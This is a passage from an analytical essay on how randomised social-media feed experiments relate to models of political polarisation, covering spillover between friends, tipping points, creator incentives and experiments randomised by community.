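| Five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Not a main outcome | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

Most models of filter bubbles vary the similarity between users and what they see, and Nyhan and colleagues changed this on Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues' second experiment added posts that agreed with the user's politics and attacked the other side. A model with one opinion per person would treat the first of these experiments as a decrease in like-minded contact and the second as an increase, and would leave out the hostility. The Facebook experiment reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts they classed as hostile.

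Piccardi and colleagues also found that the feed can change how people feel about the other party within a week, so a signed-network model of affective polarisation would need links whose strength or sign responds to content. In the identity model by Törnberg and colleagues, feelings change but don't depend on what anyone says.

The shift on X is a change in political slant. It fits simple assimilation, in which people move towards what a feed shows them, at least if they are open to it. An overall shift to the right needn't increase polarisation, since both sides could move together. If Republicans moved and Democrats didn't, as the data suggest, the parties moved apart on those issues even though their feelings about each other stayed the same.

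The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. That would explain the pattern on X in 2023, but in 2024 a week of less hostile posts affected feelings towards the other party. The type of content may therefore matter as much as how long people see it. This comparison is tentative because the studies differ in platform, year and participants, and nobody has yet varied similarity, hostility and slant separately in the same experiment.

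### What experiments on a few users can't show

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny part of the population. In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, fewer than one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users had the altered feed. Nearly everyone else, including their friends and the people who wrote the posts, kept their usual feeds.

This matters because in most opinion models people influence one another. In the earlier averaging example, where friends had 0.9 of the weight, changing everyone's feed had ten times the effect of changing one person's. If that were realistic, an experiment that rules out an individual effect of 0.12 standard deviations would rule out only population effects above 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. If friends had half the weight, the ratio would be two, and the experiment would rule out population effects above 0.24.

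Near a tipping point, the effect of changing one user's feed can be almost useless for predicting the effect of changing everyone's. The simplified reinforcement model has a tipping point at about 60% contact with one's own side. If everyone's share is 61%, the camps settle at 0.63 and −0.63. If one user's share then falls to 59%, that user moves to 0.52. If everyone's share falls to 59%, the slightest imbalance lets one side absorb the other, and the whole population ends up at 3 or −3. An experiment on a few users would show slight moderation, while the same change across the platform would end the division between the camps and make everybody more extreme.

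The experiments also leave out how creators would respond. A politician who gets attention by insulting opponents has no reason to stop because a few thousand readers no longer see the insults. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for all users would give creators a reason to write more constructively, and they cite experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising content. They therefore think their estimate is too low. This is plausible but untested, and some creators might instead learn to write hostile posts that the software rates as constructive.

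Slow effects are also hard to detect. Stray and colleagues suggest that six months was long enough to measure "equilibrium effects", because people usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But that is how long individuals take to adjust when other people's feeds stay the same. If everyone's feed changed, the population could take years to settle, as people change their contacts and creators change their posts.

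The participants' earlier use of the platforms is also a problem, since three months of a chronological feed can't undo years of ranking. The result on X gives this objection some support, because the effects of switching the algorithm on didn't disappear when people switched it off. Nyhan and colleagues found no evidence that newer Facebook users responded differently from long-standing ones, but even the newer users had been exposed to ranked feeds.

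The platforms also change. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, argues that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments because Facebook and Instagram are no longer the same products. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, quoted by EurekAlert!, warn that findings about Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today. In CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), they add that feed experiments have generally needed the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Browser extensions don't need that cooperation, but they can only rearrange or replace posts for the people who install them.

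A null result in a few treated users therefore doesn't refute a model of a whole population. But this reasoning also makes the models hard to test, because a modeller can explain away almost any null result by giving friends more weight, assuming a smaller role for the feed, or placing the population near a tipping point.

Researchers could try to test these explanations by estimating how much of the political influence on people comes from a platform, and how strongly changing one person's feed affects that person's friends. They could also test intermediate steps in a feedback loop, as Gauthier and colleagues did when they tracked whom people followed. A platform could change the feeds of whole communities, chosen at random, and leave similar communities as they were. People in the altered communities would then influence each other under the new ranking, and creators there would have a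 reason to respond to it. Online communities overlap, so some influence would still spread between them, and the platform would need many communities to detect effects as small as those in the experiments so far.
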